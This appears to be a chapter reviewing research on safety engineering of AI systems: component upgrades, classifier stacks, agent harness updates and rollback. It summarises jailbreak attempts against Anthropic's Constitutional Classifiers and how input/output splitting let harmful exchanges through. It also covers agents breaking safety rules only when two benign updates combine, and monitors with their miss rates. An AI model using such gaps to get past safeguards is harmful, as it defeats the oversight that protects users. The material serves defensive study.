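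In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried a better kind of extrapolation for language models. They note that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have a small chance of producing one. They then fitted a line, on a suitable scale, to the ten riskiest queries and extended it to predict how risky the riskiest query in a much larger set would be.

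When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Their method gets more information from each query than a pass-or-fail result does, but it assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts risk on unseen queries, but its tests used paraphrases from the same collection. Neither work can show that the trend continues to billions of queries, the kind of extrapolation Butler and Finelli warned about.

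### Certificates and the mix of inputs

Every figure in a certificate applies to the mix of inputs used in the tests, just as the payment judge's miss rate depended on the share of foreign payments. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a model that scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If the test questions come in different proportions from a user's own, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it for that user's mix.

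Test sets designed to find faults are especially poor evidence about failure rates, because engineers deliberately put too many hard cases in them. Zhao notes that engineers can correct for this by reweighting the results if they know how common each kind of case is in use. If they don't, they can calculate the failure rate for a range of plausible mixes. In the chemical-hazard test, letting the share of simple chemicals vary between 5% and 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, widened the range for the failure rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

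A change in the mix of inputs also changes how strongly failures are correlated. In the earlier example of two programs that fail only on hard inputs, one input in ten was hard, and the joint failure rate was ten times the product of the separate rates. If half the inputs were hard, the joint rate would be only twice the product, although neither program had changed. An overlap measured in one company may therefore be wrong for another.

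Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their certificate to the tested tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents, and say that a model upgrade invalidates it. Attackers choose which cases to send, and will keep sending whichever kind they find the stack handles worst. A builder who expects attacks therefore needs a separate certificate for each kind of case, and can rely only on the weakest certificate.

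## Does improving one component improve the system?

A certificate for a system lapses when a builder replaces one of its components. Builders do this all the time, usually because a new version has scored better on its own tests. A better component can leave the system no better or even make it worse, though builders tend to assume that the system improves too. Yang's extra rule pack, for example, improved a rule layer but not the stack around it.

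*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls the worst case a "self-defeating improvement". Suppose component v passes its output to component w. Engineers replace v with v′, which makes fewer errors on v's own test, and then retrain w on the new outputs to produce w′. The change is a self-defeating improvement if w′ makes more errors on w's test than w did. The retraining rules out outdated training data as the cause.

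### Where the loss comes from

Let L(w∘v) be the error rate of w when it works from v's output, and L* the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach from the original data. Wu and colleagues split the difference into three parts:

L(w∘v) − L* = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

The upstream error is what would remain even if w made the best possible use of v's output. The approximation error arises when w cannot represent the rule that makes the best use of that output. The estimation error arises when w could represent a good rule but does not learn it from limited data. If an update to v raises w's error rate, at least one of these three errors has grown.

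The upstream error can grow when an image model gets better at telling cats from dogs. The better model may represent all dogs almost identically, which is fine for that task. But a second component that identifies breeds from those representations then loses the information it needs, and retraining that component cannot recover it.

The approximation error can grow even when no information is lost. Suppose one component reads the amount on each invoice and another flags every amount above a cut-off that it learns. One supplier's genuine invoices are for $100, and the forgeries are for $50 or $150. The old reader misreads every $50 as $500, so a cut-off of $125 catches all the forgeries. The new reader gets every amount right, but then no cut-off separates the forged invoices from the genuine ones.

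A second component that could learn two cut-offs would solve this problem, given enough examples. If it has only six labelled invoices and none is a $50 forgery, it will probably learn only the upper cut-off. The same six invoices were enough with the old reader, so in this case the estimation error has grown.

When two components feed a third, the upstream error also includes a compatibility error, which depends on how well the two work together. For example, two detectors might check 100 invoices, of which 50 are forged. One catches 40 of the forgeries. The other catches only 30, but these include the 10 that the first one misses. Neither raises a false alarm, so a third component that flags whatever either detector flags is right on all 100 invoices. Engineers then replace the weaker detector with one that catches the same 40 forgeries as the first. The new detector is right on 90 invoices,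 up from 80 for the old one, but the system is now right on only 90 instead of 100.

### A better depth model and worse detectors

Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a system for self-driving cars. A depth model compares images from two cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them, called its disparity. Nearby points shift more, so disparity indicates depth. Separate detectors use the resulting 3D picture to find cars and pedestrians.

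The old depth model had learned to minimise errors in depth, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. On the depth model's own test, the average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. After retraining, the detectors achieved these scores for average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without false detections:

| Detector | Old depth model | New depth model |
|---|---|---|
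| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

Frustum PointNet's score for pedestrians held steady in 3D, but on a flat map seen from above it fell from 50.5 to 48.3.

The two losses probably had different causes. The new depth model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond, and most cars were far away, so the car detectors received worse depth estimates overall. The pedestrian detectors were tested only on people within 20 metres, where the new model was better, but they had also trained on distant people, whose outlines had become noisier, making it harder to learn what a person looks like. When Wu and colleagues removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from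 44.1 to 46.1.

That repair only partly succeeded, because 34.2 is no better than the 34.4 Point-RCNN scored with the old depth model and the full training data. The losses for cars are about one point each and come without a margin of error, so they are weaker evidence than the seven-point loss for pedestrians. The experiment also depends on what counts as an improvement, since testing the depth model separately at each distance would have shown it getting worse where the cars were.

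### A corrected detector and a worse caption

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses a photo-captioning system from a 2017 study by Nushi and colleagues. A detector listed the objects in the image with a confidence score for each, a language model then wrote 500 plausible sentences about those objects, and a ranker chose the sentence that best fitted the image.

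The system described a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses at a keyboard as a bear sitting on top of a computer, although the picture contained no computer. The researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, removing the computer and raising the confidence for every object actually present to 100%. The new caption described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear", but the picture contained no person. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the higher score for glasses made the system favour sentences that mention them, and that the language model scored a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses.

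They trace the problem to missing specifications. In tax software, each component's result is right or wrong for the inputs it received, so engineers can tell which component to blame. But nobody can state what the captioner's language model should write when its input includes a bear and glasses. Fixing a bug in ordinary software can also produce a wrong total if a second bug had been cancelling it out, but engineers can use the specification to tell which bug to fix next.

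This was a correction to one image, and nobody retrained the other components, so it does not meet the strict definition of a self-defeating improvement. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

### Upgrades in current agents

Both examples use long-obsolete models. Today, developers usually upgrade an agent by putting a new language model into its existing harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, memory and tools. *MuninAI* (2026) cites results from AstaBench, a benchmark for research agents, in which a newer model modestly improved a general-purpose agent's score but lowered the scores of several specialised agents, whose harnesses had been tuned to particular models.

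An upgrade can also help every agent, but by different amounts. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same change of model raised the scores of three coding agents: pi's by 0.0152, Hermes's by 0.0067 and OpenCode's by 0.0055. A company that used pi's result to predict OpenCode's gain would have expected more than twice the actual improvement.

Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) give one reason why improving a component may not improve the system. They had built fallbacks to compensate for a weak model's mistakes, and one developer said these "turned into shackles" once the model improved. In the terms of the 2021 analysis, the rest of the system could not make full use of the better component.

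Improvements to the harness do not simply add up either. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) starts from a basic coding agent and improves its memory, tools, middleware and system prompt. Three of the four changes, each added alone, raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and their separate gains sum to 11.1 percentage points. The new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points on its own, because its instructions relied on the other three changes. All four together raised the score by 7.3 points. Several of them made the agent check its work again before finishing, so together they used up its limited turns on repeated checks.

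Even retraining the same model can invalidate earlier tuning. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) looks at corrections that help an agent recover from a failed task. A small agent selected the corrections that worked best for it and was then trained on corrections of this kind. After training, it succeeded more often on its own, but the corrections it had selected before training lost 77–84% of the added benefit that came from selecting them.

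All of this evidence is about completing tasks, and most of the upgrades helped. It suggests only that a component's own score is a poor guide to how much the system will improve, and sometimes to whether it will improve or get worse.

### Tuning each component against the final score

The natural remedy is to judge each component by its effect on the final result. If the system is one large neural network, ordinary training does this automatically. Wu and colleagues explain that such training is often impossible in systems built from separate components, because a cloud provider may own some of them, others may use methods that don't support it, and one component may serve thousands of others with conflicting needs. Running the whole system to score every small change is possible but takes a lot of computation.

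A different team, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, developed a cheaper substitute. Each component gets its own local reward, a learned score meant to rank the component's outputs in the same order as the system's final score would. If the local reward prefers output y⁺ to output y⁻, the system should do at least as well on average after y⁺ as after y⁻. Optimas works as follows:

1. It runs the system as far as one component and samples two different outputs from it.
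2. It continues from each output several times and averages the final scores.
3. It trains a language model to give a higher reward r to the output that led to the better average. The training loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability. The loss is small when the better output has a much higher reward.
4. It tunes the component to earn more reward, by choosing among prompts, retraining a model or adjusting settings.
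5. It keeps the change only if the whole system scores higher on a small validation set. It then updates the local rewards with new comparisons, because the same output may now lead to a different result.

The table compares Optimas with two other methods for tuning such systems, on five tasks with different scoring rules:

| Task | Untuned | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
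| Medical questions | 57.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions | 33.8 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. TextGrad lowered the scores of four, though only the drop on multi-step questions was large. Optimas used slightly fewer runs of the full system than either alternative, about 710 per task on average.

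Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, but they left the strongest alternatives for product recommendation and code out of the calculation. For code, the strongest alternative was the untuned system. Including both omitted alternatives lowers the average gain to about 10.6%.

The most useful result for people who test components is that the learned rewards ranked pairs of component outputs in the same order as the final score 78% of the time, while an LLM judge given 20 examples did so only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. The judge was GPT-4o, an older model, and a newer one might do better. But any judge that sees only a component's output still has to predict how the rest of the system will use it.

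Optimas still tests the whole system in its fifth step, and the local rewards mainly reduce how many candidates reach that test. The convergence proof shows only that Optimas reaches a configuration that no change to a single component can improve. Suppose two components exchange dates in an ambiguous format. Switching both to a clear format would help, but switching only one would break the exchange, so a method that changes one component at a time may never switch both.

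Local rewards also inherit the faults of the final score. On the multi-step questions, the final score measured word overlap with a reference answer, so the reward learned to prefer short answers. If a final score leaves out a rare kind of harm, every component will learn to ignore it.

### Training alignment separately

Tuning components against the whole system makes each one depend on the current versions of the others. Separate tuning is attractive because a developer can train a component once and use it with several systems. Two projects from 2025 applied this approach to alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and safe.

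*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) leaves a large model unchanged and trains a small one, the aligner, to correct it. The large model proposes likely next tokens, and the system chooses among them with probabilities proportional to a product:

P(token) ∝ P_large(token) × P_aligner(token)

If the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the aligner gives them 20% and 80%, the products are 0.12 and 0.32. The system then picks the second token 73% of the time.

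A one-billion-parameter aligner improved an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained on human preferences. The Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 68% to 72% for helpfulness and from 73% to 80% for harmlessness. The aligner also improved a version of Llama without the preference training. Training the aligner took about a quarter of the computation of ordinary fine-tuning for the large model.

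An older design, Aligner, has the small model rewrite the large one's finished answer. In the same tests, it lowered those win rates to 55% and 70%. *Leveraging Importance Sampling* attributes this to a mismatch in inputs. The small model was trained to correct answers that people had rejected, but in use it received whatever the large model wrote. If that explanation is right, separate training failed because it didn't cover the inputs the component would receive in the full system.

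The newer method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, which rules out most closed models and many pairings, including some between generations of one model family. A win rate measured on 300 prompts is uncertain by about five percentage points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Beating a reference answer on harmlessness is weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

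In *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) trained separate experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A learned router sets how much weight each expert gets on a given input. On Llama 2, adding the final fine-tuning step to the router raised the helpfulness score from 90.9% to 96.8% and the honesty score from 78.4% to 98.7%. It also raised the share of unsafe outputs from 22.9% to 30.0% on Llama 2, and by seven to eight points on the other three base models.

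This loss of safety was not visible in the overall score, which Kashyap and colleagues calculate by adding the helpfulness and honesty scores, subtracting the unsafe share and dividing by three. A large enough gain in honesty can therefore offset any loss of safety. On Llama 2, the overall score rose from 48.8 to 55.1. On a second benchmark, the same step reduced the unsafe share for all four models, so it does not always make a system less safe. A developer who needs a maximum rate of unsafe outputs has to check that rate in the combined system instead of relying on an average.

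### Where to draw the boundary

Builders also have to decide what each component can see. Anthropic changed this between two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block answers that would help someone make weapons capable of mass casualties.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In a public challenge, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break the system. Four got past all eight of the challenge's questions, one of them with a method that Anthropic considered universal.

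Whether an answer is harmful can depend on the question. "Yes, that dose is fine" may be good advice for one dose and deadly for another. Suppose question x is harmless with some answers, and answer y is harmless after some questions, but x and y together are harmful. An input classifier that never blocks harmless exchanges must allow x, and an output classifier that never blocks them must allow y, so together they allow the harmful pair. Training either classifier better cannot fix this without causing false alarms, because one checks only the question and the other checks only the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the original system's weakness to evaluating inputs and outputs separately.

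In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question as the model writes. They then reduced the computation this required in two steps. First, they had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Then they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from internal activations the guarded model already computes.

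| System | Relative added cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Here, a serious weakness means a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The last system requires about 1% more computation, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in roughly 1,700 hours of attempts.

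The evidence that judging the exchange as a whole, rather than in separate parts, made the system more robust is weaker than it appears from the table. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read the answers, which explains why it needs more compute and may explain some of its advantage. The logical argument for judging the exchange as a whole is stronger than the evidence from these counts.

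Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the new boundary. Newer models and more efficient software also account for much of the cost savings.

The two-stage design supports Leveson's point that a component's requirements should come from the system. As in Claude Code, a flag from the small first-stage classifier only triggers a second check, so that classifier can flag about 10% of traffic. An engineer who tuned it to score well on its own would probably have made it miss more attacks.

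Combining the probe with the external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. However, the probe reads the internal activations of one particular model, so Anthropic has to train a new probe when it replaces that model, but it can keep a classifier that reads only text.

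### When separate tuning is safe

A little arithmetic shows what has to hold for a better component to produce a better system. Let q be the share of cases that the component gets right. Let a be the system's success rate on those cases and b its success rate on the rest, so that the system succeeds at a rate of qa + (1 − q)b. If an update changes these values to q′, a′ and b′, the system's success rate changes by:

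(q′ − q)(a − b) + q′(a′ − a) + (1 − q′)(b′ − b)

Improving a component can make the system worse, because it can change how well the other components work with it. Builders usually overlook this effect. Suppose the system succeeds 90% of the time when the component is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Raising the component's accuracy from 90% to 95% should then add three percentage points to the system's success rate. But if the other components handle the new outputs slightly worse, and the system now succeeds only 86% of the time when the component is right, that subtracts 3.8 points, for a net loss of 0.8 points.

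Separate tuning is therefore safe when a and b stay about the same or rise. The experiments suggest four conditions for this:

- The component's test measures what the other components use, on the mix of cases they will receive. The depth model's test did not.
- No other component relies on the old version's errors or habits, or the builder has enough data to retrain those that do.
- The component can see everything its decision depends on, unlike a classifier that reads answers without the questions.
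- The rule that combines the components' results is correct.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains models on large problems whose answers come from combining answers to smaller ones. Two correct partial sums give a wrong total if the combining rule ignores a carry between them. In the addition experiments, models trained on unfiltered combinations improved at first and then got worse, and filtering the combinations restored the gains.

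If all the safeguards in a stack see the same action, replacing one with a new version cannot raise the stack's joint miss rate as long as the new version catches every harmful case the old one caught. A lower average miss rate for the new version is not enough. Suppose an old judge catches 90 of 100 harmful payments, including five that no other safeguard catches, and other safeguards catch the ten it misses. A new judge that catches 95 but misses those five would increase the number of harmful payments that get through from zero to five. Builders should therefore compare versions case by case.

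Nobody has measured how often ordinary updates break these conditions. Researchers could do so by collecting many real updates that passed their component tests and recording in advance how much they expect each one to improve the system. They would run the old and new systems on the same fresh tasks, once with the other components unchanged and once after retraining them. They would report harm separately from overall success, so that neither could hide the other. If an update changes the outcome of 5% of tasks, a study needs about 4,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a net change of one percentage point in the success rate.

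The comparison should swap one version of the component for another instead of removing the component. As *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) points out, removing a part changes the inputs the rest of the system receives, so the test no longer measures the update. If updates that met the four conditions almost never made the system worse, builders could rely on component tests for routine changes and save whole-system tests for the others. They would still need separate tests for updates that are safe one at a time but unsafe together.

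## How do safe components become unsafe when combined or updated?

Long before anyone built AI agents, telephone companies dealt with updates that were safe individually but unsafe together. Computers began to control telephone switches in the 1960s, which made it easy to add optional features such as call forwarding and voice mail. Turner and Magill (2013) point out in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* that teams may design and test these features independently, so the features may not work together. Suppose a subscriber has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy, and a second call arrives during the first. Call waiting would let the subscriber answer it, but call forwarding would send it elsewhere.

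Engineers call it a feature interaction when one feature changes how another affects the system's behaviour. Some feature interactions defeat a safeguard. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives an example in which Carol blocks all calls from Alice, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. Bob's forwarding feature replaces the caller's number with his own, because he is responsible for that part of the call. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings even though her blocking feature works correctly, because the number it receives is Bob's.

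Many interactions are useful, so engineers can't forbid them all. An accounts agent's memory of a supplier's details, for example, is valuable because the payment tool can use it. The same interaction can also be right in one situation and wrong in another. Zave asks whether Alice's calls should reach Carol if Alice forwards to Bob and Bob forwards to Carol. They should if Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, but not if Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing his office, and Carol is his secretary. The forwarding features are identical in both cases, so testing them alone can't show whether the calls should reach Carol.

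### Two harmless updates to a banking agent

Some agents now update their own harnesses as they gain experience, adding memories, rewriting prompts and creating skills or tools. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a banking agent whose rules let anyone in an authorised group access any account on a list. A prompt update adds Bob to the group, and a memory update adds an account called BoA to the list. Together, the two updates give Bob access to BoA.

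| | BoA not on the list | BoA on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Bob not in the group | Safe | Safe |
| Bob in the group | Safe | Bob can access BoA |

A reviewer who tested either update alone on the original agent would find nothing wrong. The example has the same form as Spera's theorem that safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. Because the example is only an illustration, Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments to find out whether ordinary updates cause such failures.

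They built an agent on Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, and used published methods to generate updates to its memory, prompts, skills and tools. Nobody attacked the agent or designed the updates to be harmful. For each user request and each pair of updates to different components, they ran the agent in four configurations:

1. With neither update.
2. With only the first update.
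3. With only the second update.
4. With both updates.

A pair of updates was eligible only if the agent behaved safely in the first three configurations and could still do the task with either update alone. An eligible pair counted as a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule in the fourth configuration and the record of the run showed that this behaviour arose only with both updates.

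| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible pairs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

The researchers then tested groups of three updates in all eight possible configurations. A triple was eligible only if the agent was safe and useful in the seven configurations that left out at least one update. Combining all three updates caused a failure in 15 of 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench. Testing every pair would have missed all 18 failures.

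### Why the failure rates differ so much

The 60 AgentDojo requests were all variants of one task, calculating a refund. The updates consisted of one memory, nine prompts and one tool, and every pair included the tool. The 14% rate therefore mostly describes how one tool behaved on one kind of task. Agent-SafetyBench had only 11 eligible pairs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%, even if the pairs were independent.

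Agent Security Bench covered 47 tasks for ten agents, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each agent gained one tool that could do something consequential, and Zhang and colleagues removed tasks whose wording might authorise its use. They also screened the updates on other tasks first, rejecting 61 of 235 packages because the agent failed a task or used the new tool when it had only one of the updates. This screening helps explain why 91% of the pairs were eligible, compared with 26% on AgentDojo, and it may have lowered the failure rate. Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how common these failures are in deployed agents, and averaging the three rates would not estimate this either.

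Chance may also have produced some of the failures. Suppose an agent misuses a new tool in 5% of runs, whatever other updates it has. Among pairs that pass one run in each of the first three configurations, 5% will fail the fourth even if the updates don't interact. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by inspecting the records, but they don't describe repeated runs of the same configuration, which would have measured the risk.

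An experiment with one model can show that ordinary updates sometimes become unsafe together, but not whether the problem grows or shrinks as models improve. A stronger model might not use the new tool unless asked, or it might find more ways to combine the tool with information in its memory. The model matters less when a fixed rule causes the interaction. In the banking example, Bob gains access to the account whichever model the agent uses.

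### Too many combinations to test

Suppose an agent has n memories, n prompts or skills, and n tools. The number of combinations that include items from at least two of these groups, with at most one from each, is:

3n² + n³

With ten items in each group, there are 1,300 combinations. With a hundred in each, there are 1,030,000, and adding one more item to any group creates another 10,200. Each combination may also need testing on many different requests.

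Software testers have long faced the same problem, and many use pairwise testing, in which a few tests cover every pair of settings. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair. Each cell in this grid is one test and gives the protocol to use:

| | Intel processor | AMD processor |
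|---|---|---|
| Windows | IPv4 | IPv6 |
| Linux | IPv6 | IPv4 |

Testing every pair of updates takes far fewer configurations than testing every combination, and the gap grows quickly as updates are added. Ten updates that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen configurations are enough to test every pair in all four of its possible states.

Pairwise testing finds many faults because most faults depend on only a few factors. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues describe, a single value caused about 40% of failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all the software failures in its studies involved between one and six factors. It therefore recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors when strong assurance is needed.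 But Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) point out that nobody can know in advance how many factors a system's worst fault will involve. The 18 triples that failed even though every pair had passed show why testing pairs may not be enough for agents.

Such tests are also harder to design for agents. A web server uses its operating system in every test, but an agent may have a memory that it never retrieves during testing. Six configurations would cover every pair of ten updates, but they can't show how two updates interact unless a test request makes the agent use both.

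### Checking combinations as they occur

A simpler remedy is to test each new update with all the earlier ones in place. When the banking agent's operator adds the account, Bob is already in the group, so a test of the current agent can expose the problem. Zhang and colleagues compared their approach with SHE, an existing method that re-evaluates the whole harness after each update. SHE prevented 31 of the 43 pairwise failures but needed 260 to 1,200 extra test runs per update. It can miss a failure if its test runs never activate both updates.

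Zhang and colleagues' alternative is a monitor that looks for dangerous combinations while the agent works:

1. It keeps a map of every version of every memory, prompt, skill and tool. Links in the map join groups of two or more items that have interacted or might do so.
2. After an update, it examines the items within three links of the change and proposes new groups. A small language model discards the implausible ones.
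3. During a task, it tracks which items have influenced the current decision.
4. When every item in a group has come into play, it checks the agent's next action before the action takes effect, and blocks it if it is unsafe.

The table shows how many failures remained under each method:

| Method | AgentDojo (157 pairs) | Agent-SafetyBench (11 pairs) | Agent Security Bench (1,243 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
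| No protection | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Checking every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring combinations | 2 | 0 | 1 |

On every benchmark, at most 1.27% of eligible pairs still failed with the monitor. It checked only 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action.

These results show that the monitor usually checks at the right moments, but not that it can recognise harm, because its safety check used each benchmark's own definition of a violation. An operator would have to supply that check, perhaps as an LLM judge with its own miss rate. Zhang and colleagues also report results only for pairs, although they designed the monitor to handle larger groups. Agents with the monitor completed 55–63% of tasks, about the same as or slightly more than agents whose every action was checked. Without a figure for unprotected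 agents, it is unclear how many tasks the monitor stopped agents from completing.

### Admitting a new version

When a component is replaced, earlier tests of the system may also no longer apply. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) describes a robot whose new grasping skill grips 40% harder and skips a check that the hand is aligned with the object. The robot grasps faster and succeeds more often, but the rate of anomalies rises from 5% to 18%, and its procedure for recovering from a failed grasp relied on the skipped check. A gate that judges one action at a time would allow everything the new skill does, because every movement stays within the robot's force limit.

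Qin and colleagues therefore compare each new version with the old one before activating it. They make four compatibility checks:

- **Interface:** whether the rest of the system can still call the component and use its output.
- **Policy:** whether existing rules cover everything the new version can do, including any new permissions.
- **Behaviour:** whether its success rate, timing, retries, rule violations and anomalies have changed for the worse in recorded runs.
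- **Recovery:** whether the system can still detect a failure, stop safely and return to the old version.

A candidate that passes then goes through isolated tests with disturbances such as noise and delays. Next, it runs in shadow mode, where it receives the same live inputs as the old version but controls nothing. If it does well, the system activates it and keeps monitoring it, rolling back to the old version if its behaviour gets worse.

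Qin and colleagues tested this process on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Of 42 candidate upgrades, 24 had planted faults. The compatibility checks rejected 18 of the faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 sound ones, leaving six faulty ones for the later stages to catch. Shadow mode detected 40% of the problems found before activation, including all cases of unstable retrying, which the isolated tests had missed.

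The next table shows the results after six rounds of upgrades, averaged over 15 repetitions:

| Approach | Task success | Unsafe activations | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Immediate replacement | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Checks, monitoring and rollback | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The process prevented the unsafe activations, but it achieved only about a quarter of the improvement in task success that immediate replacement did. With 15 repetitions, this difference could be due to chance. The process may also be too strict, since it appears to have rejected 54–64% of sound upgrades in a separate test under three sets of safety rules. The table labels these figures as faulty upgrades accepted, but it also shows that the process intercepted every faulty upgrade, so the label is probably wrong.

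The faults were also easier to find than real ones might be, because Qin and colleagues planted most of them to violate one of the four checks. Loosening the thresholds in the first screening by 10% cut the share of faulty upgrades that the compatibility checks caught, from 75% to 37.5%, while tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%.

### When rollback fails

Qin and colleagues disturbed upgraded skills after activation, for example by adding sensor noise or delaying the robot's movements. Rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of attempts. The remaining failures are worrying because rollback is unusually easy in the simulator, which can restore an earlier state instantly. A real arm may be holding something heavy above a person's hand when rollback begins.

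They list other ways the process could fail. A component may depend on something nobody wrote down, such as the encoding that the document search needed in Paul and Nandy's example. Test conditions may differ from real ones, an operator may set a threshold badly, and a monitor may miss a slow decline. These weaknesses can reinforce each other. For example, a working rollback is useless if the monitor never triggers it.

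Rolling back a component can also create an untested combination. Suppose a new payment tool stores suppliers' details in the agent's memory in a new format, then starts making mistakes. Restoring the old tool doesn't reverse any wrong payments already made, and the memory still contains entries in a format the old tool has never handled. Whoever rolls back a component should therefore check it against the current versions of the others, as they would any other update.

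### Do safeguards work with a different model?

When a company replaces its agent's language model, its existing safeguards may stop helping or even do harm. Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether one set of structured prompts, verification requirements and format rules helped three small models reason correctly. According to the abstract, it helped one model, had no effect on another and harmed the third.

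The published results don't support the claim of harm. Phi-3-mini, which started with the lowest accuracy (25%), improved, but Ruddell judged this qualitatively and recorded no new score. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B stayed at 50%. The test covered only twelve kinds of reasoning, and Ruddell's company sells AI governance assessments based on the same methods. At most, the experiment suggests instructions that help one model may do nothing for another.

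Ruddell also looked for a warning signal in the models' internal activity before they settled on a wrong answer. On one arithmetic puzzle with misleading instructions, Phi-3-mini produced a signal 57 tokens before it committed to the wrong answer, but Mistral 7B Instruct produced none. A monitor that relied on this signal would stop working if a company switched from Phi-3-mini to Mistral. A change of settings could also weaken the monitor, since the signal appeared in only 34% of 50 runs when Phi-3-mini's output was generated with some randomness. Ruddell has not published the formula for the signal, which makes the result hard to check.

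Xiao and colleagues' test of customer-service agents gives better evidence. A procedure written in the prompt blocked far fewer forbidden tasks when the agent used a weaker model, while contracts enforced by fixed code worked equally well with both models. Safeguards that instruct a model or read its internal activity therefore need to be retested when the model changes, but a fixed limit on payments doesn't, as long as every payment still passes through it.

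### What to retest after a change

The retest should depend on what the change could affect. For an agent like the one that pays bills, this suggests:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New memory, prompt or skill | The whole agent with all earlier updates in place, on requests that use the new item together with older ones |
| New tool or wider permission | What the agent's combined permissions now allow, then its behaviour on tasks that do not call for the new tool |
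| New version of a safeguard | The old and new versions on the same cases, then the joint miss rate and false alarms of the stack |
| New language model | The whole agent, and every safeguard that instructs the model, reads its activity or judges its output |
| Rollback | The restored component with the current versions of all the others |

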